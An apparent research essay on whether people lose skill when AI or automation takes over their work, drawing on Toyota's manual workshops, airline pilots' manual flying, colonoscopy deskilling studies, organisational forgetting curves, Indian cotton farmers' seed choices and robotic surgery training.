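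According to a longer version of the same Bloomberg report in NZ Herald, Toyota had set up about 100 manual workspaces in Japan over three years. Workers learned to make parts from scratch, then used that knowledge to reprogram the machines and cut waste. Toyota UK's *TNGA explained* quotes Kawai's reason: "An operator just pushing buttons doesn't know what is happening in the machine." The workspaces were never meant to replace the robots, and at the company's Motomachi plant, 760 robots still took part in 96 per cent of the production process.

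Toyota applies the same idea to new automation. It says staff should first do a job thoroughly by hand, remove the waste, and simplify the job until anyone can do it. They should then find a way to detect when something goes wrong, and only after that build the job into a machine. An organisation that followed this order when replacing a practice with AI would learn what the work involves before it stopped doing it.

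The reported gains are large but hard to attribute to the manual work. NZ Herald says that lessons from manual work at the forging plant helped shorten the production line by 96 per cent in three years, and that Toyota cut material waste in making crankshafts there by about 10 per cent. Jeffrey Liker, an engineering professor who has written several books about Toyota and had visited Kawai, gives a different figure in Gray's *Replacing Robots with People at Toyota*, an article on a construction company's website. He reports a 50 per cent cut in the floor space of the line used for training, and major but unquantified gains on the automated lines.

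The two reports may be describing different lines, since one gives length and the other area. Both rely on Toyota or on a writer who admires it, and neither compares these plants with similar ones that had no manual lines. Toyota also had a financial reason to use less automation. Liker notes that it had high fixed costs in the recession after 2008, lost money for the first time in fifty years, and then designed an engine assembly line with far less automation than the previous one. Some of the savings may have come from that change in policy and not from the workers' regained skill.

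Toyota's robots repeated fixed movements, so the case applies to AI only by analogy. Its central claim that machines cannot improve themselves is also weaker than it was in 2014. AI agents can now choose experiments well, as in the TasteVal tests, and a forging line has targets they can measure quickly, such as scrap and line length. They might eventually find many of the improvements that Kawai's workers found. Kawai did not want manual work for its own sake. He told Bloomberg that Toyota would install a flawless machine if one existed, but that no machine stays stable for ever.

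Toyota has kept the manual lines, but it also records how its experts work. At its Teiho plant, it uses digital tools to analyse craft workers' movements, trains newcomers with the results, and is looking into automating the skills later.

### Manual flying

Airlines use the alternating arrangement. Autopilots fly most of a typical flight, but pilots must be able to take over, so they hand-fly some take-offs and approaches. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported in a safety alert that its analysis of flight data had found an increase in errors during manual flying. It warned that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. The European regulator published similar advice that year, and the FAA expanded its guidance in 2022. These are only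 recommendations, so airlines can decide how much manual flying to allow.

An accident six months after the FAA's alert shows the risk of the opposite policy. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly, struck a sea wall and broke apart, killing three of the 307 people on board. US investigators found that Asiana stressed full use of automation and did not encourage manual flying on normal flights. They concluded that the pilot would probably have noticed and corrected the falling speed if he had flown the 777 by hand more often in training. They also blamed the complexity of the automatic throttle, which the crew had misunderstood, so lack of practice was only one cause.

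Simulator studies differ somewhat on which skills fade. Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, and three colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

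*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann, found evidence that hand control fades too. They asked 126 airline pilots to fly a precision approach by hand, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who land only a few times a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that lack of practice caused the gap. Both studies can be right, because pilots may lose some precision and still fly acceptably.

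Autopilots mostly follow rules that engineers wrote, so this evidence applies to AI only by analogy. It suggests that when people work without AI, they should do the thinking as well as the visible action. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but still follows steering cues from the flight computer practises controlling the plane by hand, but not working out where to go. Similarly, a doctor who reads scans without AI after software has sorted them by urgency gets no practice at spotting which patient can't wait.

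Manual practice on normal flights is also mostly limited to good conditions, because practising in a storm would put passengers at risk. Airlines use simulators to train pilots for emergencies. Other trades may have no simulator, and a set of old cases is a weaker substitute because it contains only what somebody recorded.

Automation has made flying safer overall. The newest generation of airliners is the most automated and has the lowest rate of fatal accidents. Regulators therefore want pilots to do enough manual flying to stay competent while the autopilot does the rest.

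### Advice before or after the person decides

Letting AI advise while a person decides is easy to introduce because nobody's job title has to change. It can also teach people, as it did the customer-support agents in the previous section's study, who kept some of their gains when the assistant went down. But it is easy to stop thinking when the advice arrives before one has considered the case, and reviewers often miss errors in answers that look plausible.

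One remedy for automation bias is to have people make their own choice before they see the AI's suggestion, then let them change it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two others, in which people had to ask for the suggestion or wait for it. The 199 participants were choosing how to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Together, the three designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than showing them the AI's answer with an explanation did. People still accepted some wrong suggestions, and they liked the most effective designs least. The experiment is direct evidence that these designs reduce automation bias, but it was short and the participants were not experts, so it provides little evidence about whether the designs preserve skill over years.

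Deciding first also leaves a record of what the person thought before the AI could influence them. An organisation can use this record to repeat the test for private information and find out whether its experts still add anything. If they always see the AI's answer first, their decisions gradually come to copy it and the test stops working. If deciding first on every case would take too long, staff can do so for a random sample.

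### Scoring a role before automating it

These choices are easier to defend if an organisation makes them by a stated method. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose one. They work at a research laboratory of the bank Santander, and their protocol puts each role through a series of tests, called gates:

1. Automation must bring a net benefit of at least 15 per cent. If it doesn't, a person keeps the role.
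2. The score for loss of tacit knowledge must be below 0.70. If it isn't, a person keeps the role.
3. The score for lost resilience, such as having no manual fallback, must be below 0.70. If it isn't, a person keeps the role.
4. The score for regulatory risk must be below 0.70. If it isn't, AI does the work and a person supervises.
5. The score for damage to trust must be below 0.70. If it isn't, AI assists and a person decides.

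A role that passes all five checks still needs a person to supervise the AI if the weighted average of its four risk scores is 0.60 or more.

The second gate is the one that deals with practical knowledge. Its score is

0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality.

Each input runs from 0 to 1. Codifiability is the share of the role's judgement that somebody could write down as rules. Irreversibility depends on how long the role takes to learn and whether only a few people know it. Criticality depends on how much harm an error causes and how many other tasks rely on the role.

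In an invented example, a bank's fraud investigator scores 0.3 for codifiability, 0.8 for irreversibility and 0.6 for criticality. The total is 0.4 × (1 − 0.3) + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.70. AI can take over a role only if the total is below 0.70, so the bank keeps the investigator. The table shows the results under other weights.

| Weight on (1 − codifiability) | Weight on irreversibility | Weight on criticality | Score | Result at this gate |
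|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.70 | Keep the investigator |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.70 | Keep the investigator |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.72 | Keep the investigator |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.68 | Go on to the next gate |

Changing the weight on codifiability does not change the result as long as the other two weights stay equal, because 0.7 is halfway between 0.8 and 0.6. Moving weight from irreversibility to criticality does. The weights came from discussion within the laboratory, not from data on past automation, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say each industry should set its own. Because a manager who wants to automate a role could then look for weights that allow it, they recommend that someone sign off on every change.

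Errors in the inputs can matter even more. Codifiability combines a rating from 1 to 5 of how much expert judgement the job needs, the share of cases that are exceptions, and a rating of how well documented the job is. If an analyst rates the investigator's need for judgement at 4 instead of 5, the score falls from 0.70 to about 0.66 and the role passes the gate. If instead 54 per cent of cases are exceptions but the analyst counts only 14 per cent, because staff settle most of them without logging them, the score falls to about 0.64. The analyst has to guess the codifiability of knowledge that nobody has described, and automation can appear safer when staff have recorded less.

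An example in *When Not to Automate* seems to have this problem. The coaching of managers scores 0.08 for loss of tacit knowledge, barely above the 0.00 for typing in invoices, although good coaching surely depends on much that nobody writes down. The protocol still leaves coaching to a person, but only because coaching scores 0.83 for damage to trust. The roles in these examples are invented and simplified. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have no results yet from checking the protocol against past automation decisions, and have not measured whether two analysts would give the same ratings.

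They also propose projecting each score into the future. By default, the tacit-knowledge score rises by 0.03 a year, because people get less practice once AI handles the routine cases. A role that scores 0.62 today would reach 0.71 in three years, so the organisation would automate it now and reconsider it then. Waiting makes sense for regulatory risk, since a firm can add supervision when the law changes, but not for tacit knowledge, because by the third year the people whose knowledge made the role risky may have left. If the projection shows a role becoming too risky to automate within a few years, the organisation should keep at least a small group doing it manually from the start.

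A separate check covers whole processes. It gives a warning if AI does 80 per cent or more of the work, measured by time, and no regulation requires a person at any step. In one example, a bank automates all five steps of making a loan, each of which looked safe on its own, and has no step left where a person could take over. The warning disappears if the law requires a person to supervise one step. That exception is too generous, because requiring someone to supervise a step doesn't keep them able to do the work or give them any practice at the other four.

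An organisation can still use the score if it treats codifiability as a range. It should first watch staff do the work and count the exceptions they settle themselves, then have two people rate the role separately. If plausible ratings give different results, the organisation should choose a reversible arrangement, such as keeping a small manual group, since it can automate the remaining work later.

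## Measuring whether skill declines once AI is in use

An organisation that keeps some people in practice still needs to know whether they are keeping their skill. Skill decay is hard to see while an AI system is running, because the results managers look at combine the work of the person and the system. It shows only when people work without the system, and few workplaces record how well they do then. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors still carry out the examination and the AI only marks things on their screen.

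### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a flexible camera to look for growths in the large bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The doctor can usually remove adenomas during the examination. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

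Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI system for detecting growths during colonoscopy, as part of a trial. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the examinations without AI in roughly the three months before installation with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

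Before the centres had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (interval 0.53 to 0.89) after adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between doctors.

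In the same later months, doctors using AI found an adenoma in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3 per cent). This was higher than their unaided rate at the time and lower than their unaided rate before they had AI, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The fall varied greatly between centres.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, in examinations without it | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
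| **1** | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | 8.4 |
| **2** | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | 0.8 |
| **3** | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | 12.1 |
| **4** | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | 3.8 |

Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be 4.5 points and no longer statistically significant. Most of the doctors found adenomas less often, and four found them more often. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men. In both comparisons, the group with the highest starting rate fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. If a centre had an unusually good autumn by luck, its rate would probably have dropped back with or without AI.

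### Other explanations for the fall

Because the AI switched on and off by date, the trial allows a fair comparison of examinations with and without it in the later months. Comparing the periods before and after installation is less reliable because no centre went through the same months without getting AI, so anything else that changed around the turn of the year could have lowered the rate.

The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The number rose because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres gave the free slots to people on the waiting list for diagnostic examinations. The study counted only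 diagnostic examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have risen less steeply.

A record of how long doctors spent looking would help to settle this, but the researchers did not have one. In the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) calls this an important gap. Zhou also finds it unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group.

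The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, which would raise it. Adjusting for these differences hardly altered the result. But the adjustment split age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and the centres did not record a reason for more than a third of the examinations. People from a waiting list may have been healthier in ways that the records don't show.

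The detection rate with AI is a further reason for caution. If the doctors had become careless only when working without AI, and AI was helping them the rest of the time, their rate with AI should have been above the original 28.4 per cent. It was 25.3 per cent, as one would expect if a change in patients or workload had lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues propose another interpretation. Randomised trials usually find that AI raises detection, but the benefit would look larger than it is if doctors in those trials had got worse at working unaided. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

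The study also can't show whether patients were harmed. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) per examination before and 0.063 after. They found six cancers before and eight after. Both are too rare for a few months of data to reveal a change.

### Lost skill or lost attention

Doctors' detection rate can fall because they have lost the skill to pick out a pale, flat growth even when they look hard for it, or because they still have the skill but look less carefully after getting used to a machine that marks growths. We therefore can't tell from the rate alone whether they have lost skill or attention.

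Osmani doubted that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they make decisions without it. This explanation is more about attention than ability, although their paper's title refers to deskilling. The paper cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over a smaller part of the picture when AI was marking growths, and another in which readers of breast X-rays detected less when they expected computer help. Both experiments measured behaviour while the help was present or expected, so neither shows a lasting loss of skill.

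Levartovsky and Kopylov wrote to the journal that they feared doctors wait for the AI's markings instead of searching systematically. They also noted that the Polish detection rate left out flat growths called sessile serrated lesions. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the effect might be larger for these lesions, which take more mental effort to spot, and described their study as "hypothesis-generating".

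Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), writing in the same issue, suggested that doctors using AI may shift effort from spotting growths to exposing the folds where growths hide. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The idea is plausible, but the Polish study can't test it because it did not measure how well doctors exposed the bowel wall.

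The distinction between lost attention and lost skill matters most when an organisation chooses a remedy. A reminder or a change of routine may restore attention, while lost skill calls for retraining. The distinction matters less in the first hours of a cyber-attack or computer failure, when patients would be worse off either way. An organisation can tell the two apart by measuring more than the detection rate.

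| What to measure | If doctors have lost skill | If doctors have lost attention |
|---|---|---|
| **Score on new recorded clips, in a test without AI** | Falls | Stays about the same |
| **Time spent looking, and eye movements, in unaided examinations** | May not change | Fall |
| **Unaided detection rate after the AI is switched off for good** | Recovers slowly, with practice | Recovers quickly |

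### Studies that found no decline

A Norwegian trial has since followed 13 doctors as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which tracks the adenoma detection rate and needs no laboratory analysis.

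| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced (more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies)** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000)** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it but made no significant difference to the others. Neither group was significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided rate fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The decline might therefore be temporary, which would fit reduced attention better than a loss of skill.

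The Norwegian result does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall of about five percentage points. The trial needed roughly 1,370 examinations per phase to detect the five-point change it was planned around, and it reached that number only by combining the two groups. Three of the less experienced doctors did 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. That phase also came long after the first, so doctors may have improved over time and hidden a loss, and the trial had no comparison group to measure that improvement.

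*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital in Japan from 2021 to 2023. Half its examination rooms had AI, so its doctors kept switching between working with and without it, as the Polish doctors did. The researchers compared 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without, matched on recorded characteristics. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25 per cent before the AI arrived got better at unaided work, and the others stayed about the same.

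An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called this the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill these doctors. It also noted that the study covered a single hospital and that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. It wrongly says the decline in the Polish study was "especially among less experienced endoscopists", when all 19 were highly experienced. Three years is long enough for a lasting loss to appear, but also for doctors to improve for other reasons.

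The Japanese data raise a separate question about whether the detection rate measures the right thing. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that doctors found more invasive cancers and more high-grade adenomas, the ones closest to cancer, when they worked without AI. They suspect that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues, in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), answer that these lesions were mostly large and easy to see, so hidden differences between the patients are a more likely cause.

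The percentages in this exchange, such as 1.8 against 0.7 per cent for cancer, seem to be shares of the growths found, not of the patients examined. Each group had 2,356 patients. Doctors found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, a gap worth following up. The difference in high-grade adenomas was small, with 79 found without AI and 72 with it. Anyone tracking skill should report detection by size and severity, because a doctor could keep the same overall rate by finding small growths while missing more of the dangerous ones.

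Some accounts overstate this evidence. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes the Polish study under a subheading that says reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians". Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that researchers need more studies to confirm the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the existing evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. The review's nine main studies include the Polish one but not the Norwegian trial or the Japanese study, both of which would have strengthened the case for caution. As of December 2026, a decline in unaided performance while AI is in routine use is plausible but unproven, and no colonoscopy study has shown that it lasts after the AI is removed.

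### How many examinations a check needs

A hospital that wants to run its own check has to decide how many examinations to compare. The usual formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent requires about 820 examinations in each group. The calculation is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.203 + 0.174) ÷ 0.06². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of this size. The 0.203 and 0.174 are p(1 − p) for the two rates, and 0.06 is the difference between them.

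| Fall to detect | Examinations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| **28.4% to 18.4%** | About 280 |
| **28.4% to 22.4%** | About 820 |
| **28.4% to 25.4%** | About 3,400 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many examinations. The Polish study, with 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 648 after, had about a 75 per cent chance of detecting a fall of the size it reported. Studies of this size tend to overestimate the falls they detect, because a smaller observed fall would not have reached statistical significance.

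These numbers make it almost impossible to check one doctor this way. A doctor who does 300 colonoscopies a year, half of them without AI, would need more than five years to reach 820 unaided examinations. Testing individuals on recorded clips is more practical, because one session can contain as many growths as a doctor would normally see in months.

The formula also treats every examination as independent, but examinations by the same doctor tend to resemble one another. If a hospital group gives AI to some doctors and not to others, it has to multiply the number of examinations from the formula by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of examinations per doctor and ρ measures how alike one doctor's examinations are. With 41 examinations each and an invented ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.8, so the group would need 36 doctors on each side instead of 20. Comparing the same doctors before and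 after reduces this problem, but makes it hard again to separate the AI's effect from everything else that changed.

### Designing a better check

The most urgent step is to measure unaided skill before deployment, because this baseline can't be measured once everybody has used AI. It should cover at least as many examinations as the formula requires, in the same months of the year as the later comparison. It should include the reason for each examination and the time spent looking, which the Polish researchers lacked, and video without AI markings.

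Measuring skill after deployment requires running some sessions without AI, and these should be chosen at random. If managers choose them, they may pick quiet days or easy patients. Randomizing patient by patient, just before each examination, is safer than randomizing by day, because staff who know the schedule can move difficult cases. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals report performance with and without AI separately. The sessions without AI can also serve as practice.

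To find out whether doctors have got worse since AI arrived, a hospital group needs to compare them with doctors at sites that don't have it yet. Random AI-off sessions alone show only how much the AI adds today. A group can rarely install AI everywhere at once, so it can draw lots for the order. The US Department of Veterans Affairs did something close to this between October 2022 and February 2023. According to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a news report from the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA), randomised deployment put AI devices in 42 of its facilities while 97 others served as controls, and researchers had records of 71,594 colonoscopies from before the change. They measured detection with AI available. Adding AI-off sessions would have let them measure unaided skill too.

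Suppose unaided detection falls from 28 to 22 per cent at the hospitals with AI and from 28 to 24 per cent at those still waiting. Four of the six points must have come from something other than AI, such as a change in patients, but a simple before-and-after study would have attributed all six to AI. To detect a six-point difference between the two changes, researchers would need about 1,700 examinations in each of the four sets (before and after, at both kinds of hospital), before allowing for similarity among examinations by the same doctor.

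Doctors know whether the AI is on during a colonoscopy, but a second doctor can review the unmarked videos in random order, without knowing which were recorded before deployment, and note every visible growth. If the first doctor missed growths that are visible in the video, the problem is noticing them. If the later videos show less of the bowel wall, the problem is handling the camera. A detection rate combines these two failures, which need different training.

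Doctors may miss growths in some patients when they work without AI. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with AI and 36.7 per cent without. With that difference, doctors doing 820 examinations without AI would find adenomas in about 66 fewer patients. Using the Polish gap of 2.9 points, the figure is about 24. It may be close to zero at hospitals like Zhou's, where AI made no significant difference in a three-month trial. A hospital can reduce the number of missed adenomas by running only as many AI-off sessions as the calculation requires, and by using the clips for individual tests.

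Continuous monitoring can catch a decline earlier than a yearly comparison. The Japanese researchers used a running total called CUSUM (cumulative sum). In its simplest form, with a target of 25 per cent, the total rises by 0.75 whenever a doctor finds an adenoma and falls by 0.25 whenever the doctor finds none. The total stays near zero for a doctor who is on target, but reaches about −6 after 100 examinations for one whose rate has slipped to 19 per cent. Luck alone moves the total by four or five points over that many examinations, so a drop of this size is a reason to review the doctor's videos but doesn't establish that the doctor's skill has declined.

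### How fast organisations forget

Whole organisations can lose ability as well, and economists measured this long before AI was common. They start from the learning curve, the tendency of a factory to need fewer hours of labour for each unit as it gains experience. To allow for forgetting, they treat experience as a stock that shrinks:

experience this month = λ × experience last month + units made last month

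λ is the share of its experience that an organisation keeps from one month to the next. A value of 1 means it forgets nothing, and 0.96 means it loses 4 per cent each month. Researchers choose the value of λ that best explains the hours the factory actually used.

In 2000 the economist Lanier Benkard published estimates of how much production experience Lockheed retained while building its TriStar airliner. The labour needed for each aircraft fell at first, as the learning curve predicts, but rose again after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. Benkard estimated that about 61 per cent of the experience held at the start of a year remained at the end. Experience also carried over only partly from one version of the aircraft to the next.

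Other studies give very different rates. The best-known study is of the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War.

| Work | Estimated loss of experience | Share left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|
| **Liberty ships (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990)** | About 25% a month | About 3% |
| **Liberty ships, re-estimated (Thompson, 2007)** | 3.6% to 5.7% a month | 49% to 64% |
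| **TriStar airliners (Benkard, 2000)** | About 4% a month | About 61% |
| **Pizza shops (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995)** | About 17% a week | Almost none |

The two Liberty ship estimates describe the same wartime programme, so the estimated rate depends on the method as much as the setting. The rates in this table are therefore not a sound basis for estimating skill loss among nurses or fraud investigators. The equation can still illustrate the effect of reduced practice. Suppose a workshop makes 10 units a month by hand and forgets 4 per cent of its accumulated experience a month. Its experience settles at 250 units, where the 10 units it adds each month replace the 10 it forgets. If a machine takes over and the workshop makes only 2 units a month by hand, its experience falls to about 173 units after a year and eventually to 50, so a small amount of manual work slows the loss but does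 not prevent it.

These cases apply to AI only by analogy. Production fell because orders or wartime demand changed, not because machines replaced workers' judgment. Hours per aircraft can also rise for reasons other than forgetting, such as a new design or a shortage of parts. Lockheed still had its drawings and manuals when production slowed, which suggests that some of the knowledge it lost was never in them, but the estimates can't show how much.

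### Measuring the knowledge that the AI lacks

None of these studies measures uncodified knowledge directly. The colonoscopy studies measure performance on one task, and the factory studies measure hours of labour. Both measures reflect what people learned from manuals as well as what they picked up at work. A steady result can therefore hide the most important loss when AI replaces a practice, that of things people notice but the system does not detect.

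A hospital could count the adenomas that doctors find and the AI misses, using the videos it already needs for a blind second reading. It would run the AI on the videos of unaided examinations without showing the doctors its output. Suppose that in the baseline year the doctors find 300 adenomas and the AI marks 270 of them, leaving 30 that only the doctors found. Two years later the doctors find 290, and the AI marks 285 of them. The total has barely changed, but the number that only the doctors found has fallen from 30 to 5, perhaps because they have learned to look for what the AI marks.

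The hospital has to run the same version of the AI on both sets of videos, because a newer version might mark growths that the old one missed and make the doctors appear to have lost skill. The count covers only what the camera shows, so it leaves out a doctor's feel for the instrument or a remark from the patient that prompts a second look.

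## How people learn a practice, and what AI does to that learning

The colonoscopy studies followed doctors who had already learned their trade. A practice also depends on newcomers learning its skills and experienced people learning to work with new tools and materials. In the early 2000s, cotton growers in Warangal, a district in southern India, found it very hard to learn anything reliable about the seeds they planted. The case is an analogy, since AI played no part in it, but an anthropologist recorded in unusual detail how the learning failed.

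### How Warangal's cotton growers stopped testing their seeds

Farmers can learn about a seed from their own fields, from other farmers or from outside experts. Stone (2007), in *Agricultural Deskilling and the Spread of Genetically Modified Cotton in Warangal*, calls learning from one's own results environmental learning, and learning by imitation or teaching social learning. The two kinds normally support each other. Farmers who copy a neighbour assume that somebody has tested the seed, and those who test a seed themselves compare their harvest with their neighbours'.

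Warangal had hardly any government advisers, and most outside information about cotton seed came from the companies promoting it. These companies gave free seed to prominent farmers and sometimes bused others in to see the crop. Farmers later remembered who had grown the seed, but rarely anything about the plants beyond "good yield".

Testing seeds at home had also become very difficult. Nearly all growers used hybrid seed, which they had to buy again every year. The 37 shops Stone surveyed sold 125 brands from 61 companies between 2003 and 2005. Of the 78 brands they sold in 2005, only 24 had been on sale since 2003. Some companies sold identical seed under different names, and packs of a single brand could contain different seed. Pests damaged one field but not the next, which could hide differences between brands.

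Yields that farmers reported for 2003 show how hard it is to tell from one's own plots which brand of seed is better. A brand called Vishwanath averaged 9.3 quintals (930 kilograms) an acre and another called Tulasi averaged 8.1, but results varied widely between plantings, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 3.1. If a farmer planted one plot of each, and the two plots varied as much as plantings across the district did, Tulasi would yield more about 38 per cent of the time. Even after three seasons, the farmer's averages would favour the wrong brand about 30 per cent of the time, and by then most of the brands in the shops would be new. Plots on one farm share weather, so a real comparison would be somewhat easier, unless pests attacked only one plot.

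Most farmers in Warangal did not test new cotton seed on a small area first. In 2003, 59 per cent of their seed choices were brands they had never planted before, and 70 per cent of the households that tried a new brand planted it on all their cotton land. According to a 1943 study, farmers in Iowa typically planted hybrid maize on 30 per cent of their maize land when they first tried it. Farmers in Warangal's villages switched from one favourite brand to another. In 2004, farmers in Kalleda replaced a brand called Brahma with one called Gemini, while farmers in neighbouring Ravuru ignored Gemini. Stone interviewed 12 of Kalleda's Gemini growers, and none could name a particular trait that had led them to choose it. In a wider survey, 45 per cent of farmers did not know how much water their main cotton seed needed.

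Saireddipally, a village of better-educated settlers who had led the way into commercial cotton, changed brands more gradually. Of the 14 households there that tried a new brand in 2003, four planted it on half their cotton land or less, compared with 22 of 151 across all six villages Stone surveyed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some farmers in the same seed market could still learn from their fields.

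Genetically modified cotton, which produces its own insecticide, then went from 1 per cent of the surveyed shops' cotton sales in 2003 to 62 per cent in 2005. Monsanto, which developed the technology, took this as evidence that farmers had judged well. Stone argues that it was another fad, this time across the whole district. The seed may still have been good. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *New findings in India's Bt cotton controversy*, Stone later found that village yields were 18 per cent higher in 2007 than in 2003, a year with similar rainfall. Farmers can therefore lose the ability to judge a technology and still benefit from it. The loss matters because they still have to choose a seed every year, and they may not notice when a good one stops working.

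Stone names three conditions that make it hard for people to learn from their own results: the technology's effects vary, people cannot be sure what they are using, and the technology changes faster than they can learn. Staff who work with AI systems may face all three, since the same question can produce different answers and a supplier can change the model with little notice. An organisation can make learning easier by keeping one version of the model for a fixed period and telling staff when it changes.

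### AI advice to farmers

Farm chatbots could fill the gap that absent government advisers left in places like Warangal. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five such services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Farmers can ask questions by voice, and a language model answers using weather, soil and market data and a curated collection of agricultural texts. A study of 800 farmers found a net promoter score of about 60. This is the percentage of users who would strongly recommend a service minus the percentage who are unhappy with it, so roughly 60 per cent or more were enthusiastic.

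Farmers may be satisfied with the advice whether they are learning from it or coming to depend on it. Farmer.Chat, a chatbot from the development organisation Digital Green, has also been hard for outsiders to evaluate. *AgroAskAI* (2025), a paper about another advisory system, reports that users had to upload their own content or join a registered team. These studies do not show whether farmers have lost or kept their skills. As with doctors, researchers could find out by testing how well farmers identify pests or choose a planting date without their phones.

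The Warangal case suggests that if a chatbot recommends the same seed to everyone, a whole district could adopt it at once without anybody testing it. The chatbot could instead suggest that a farmer try the seed on a small strip, and it could ask about the result after the harvest. The farmer would learn from the trial, and the service would get local evidence that its texts may lack.

### Surgical trainees and robots

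Some skills can be learned only by taking part in an expert's work, and a machine can end that participation by letting the expert work without help. In a two-year study published in 2019, the management scholar Matthew Beane compared robotic with conventional surgery at American teaching hospitals. In conventional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs help, so trainees hold tissue aside, stitch and cut, and do more as the surgeon comes to trust them. In robotic surgery, one surgeon can control the instruments alone from a console, so the trainees in the study spent much of the operation watching. Letting them take the controls slowed the operation, and the surgeon could easily take over again.

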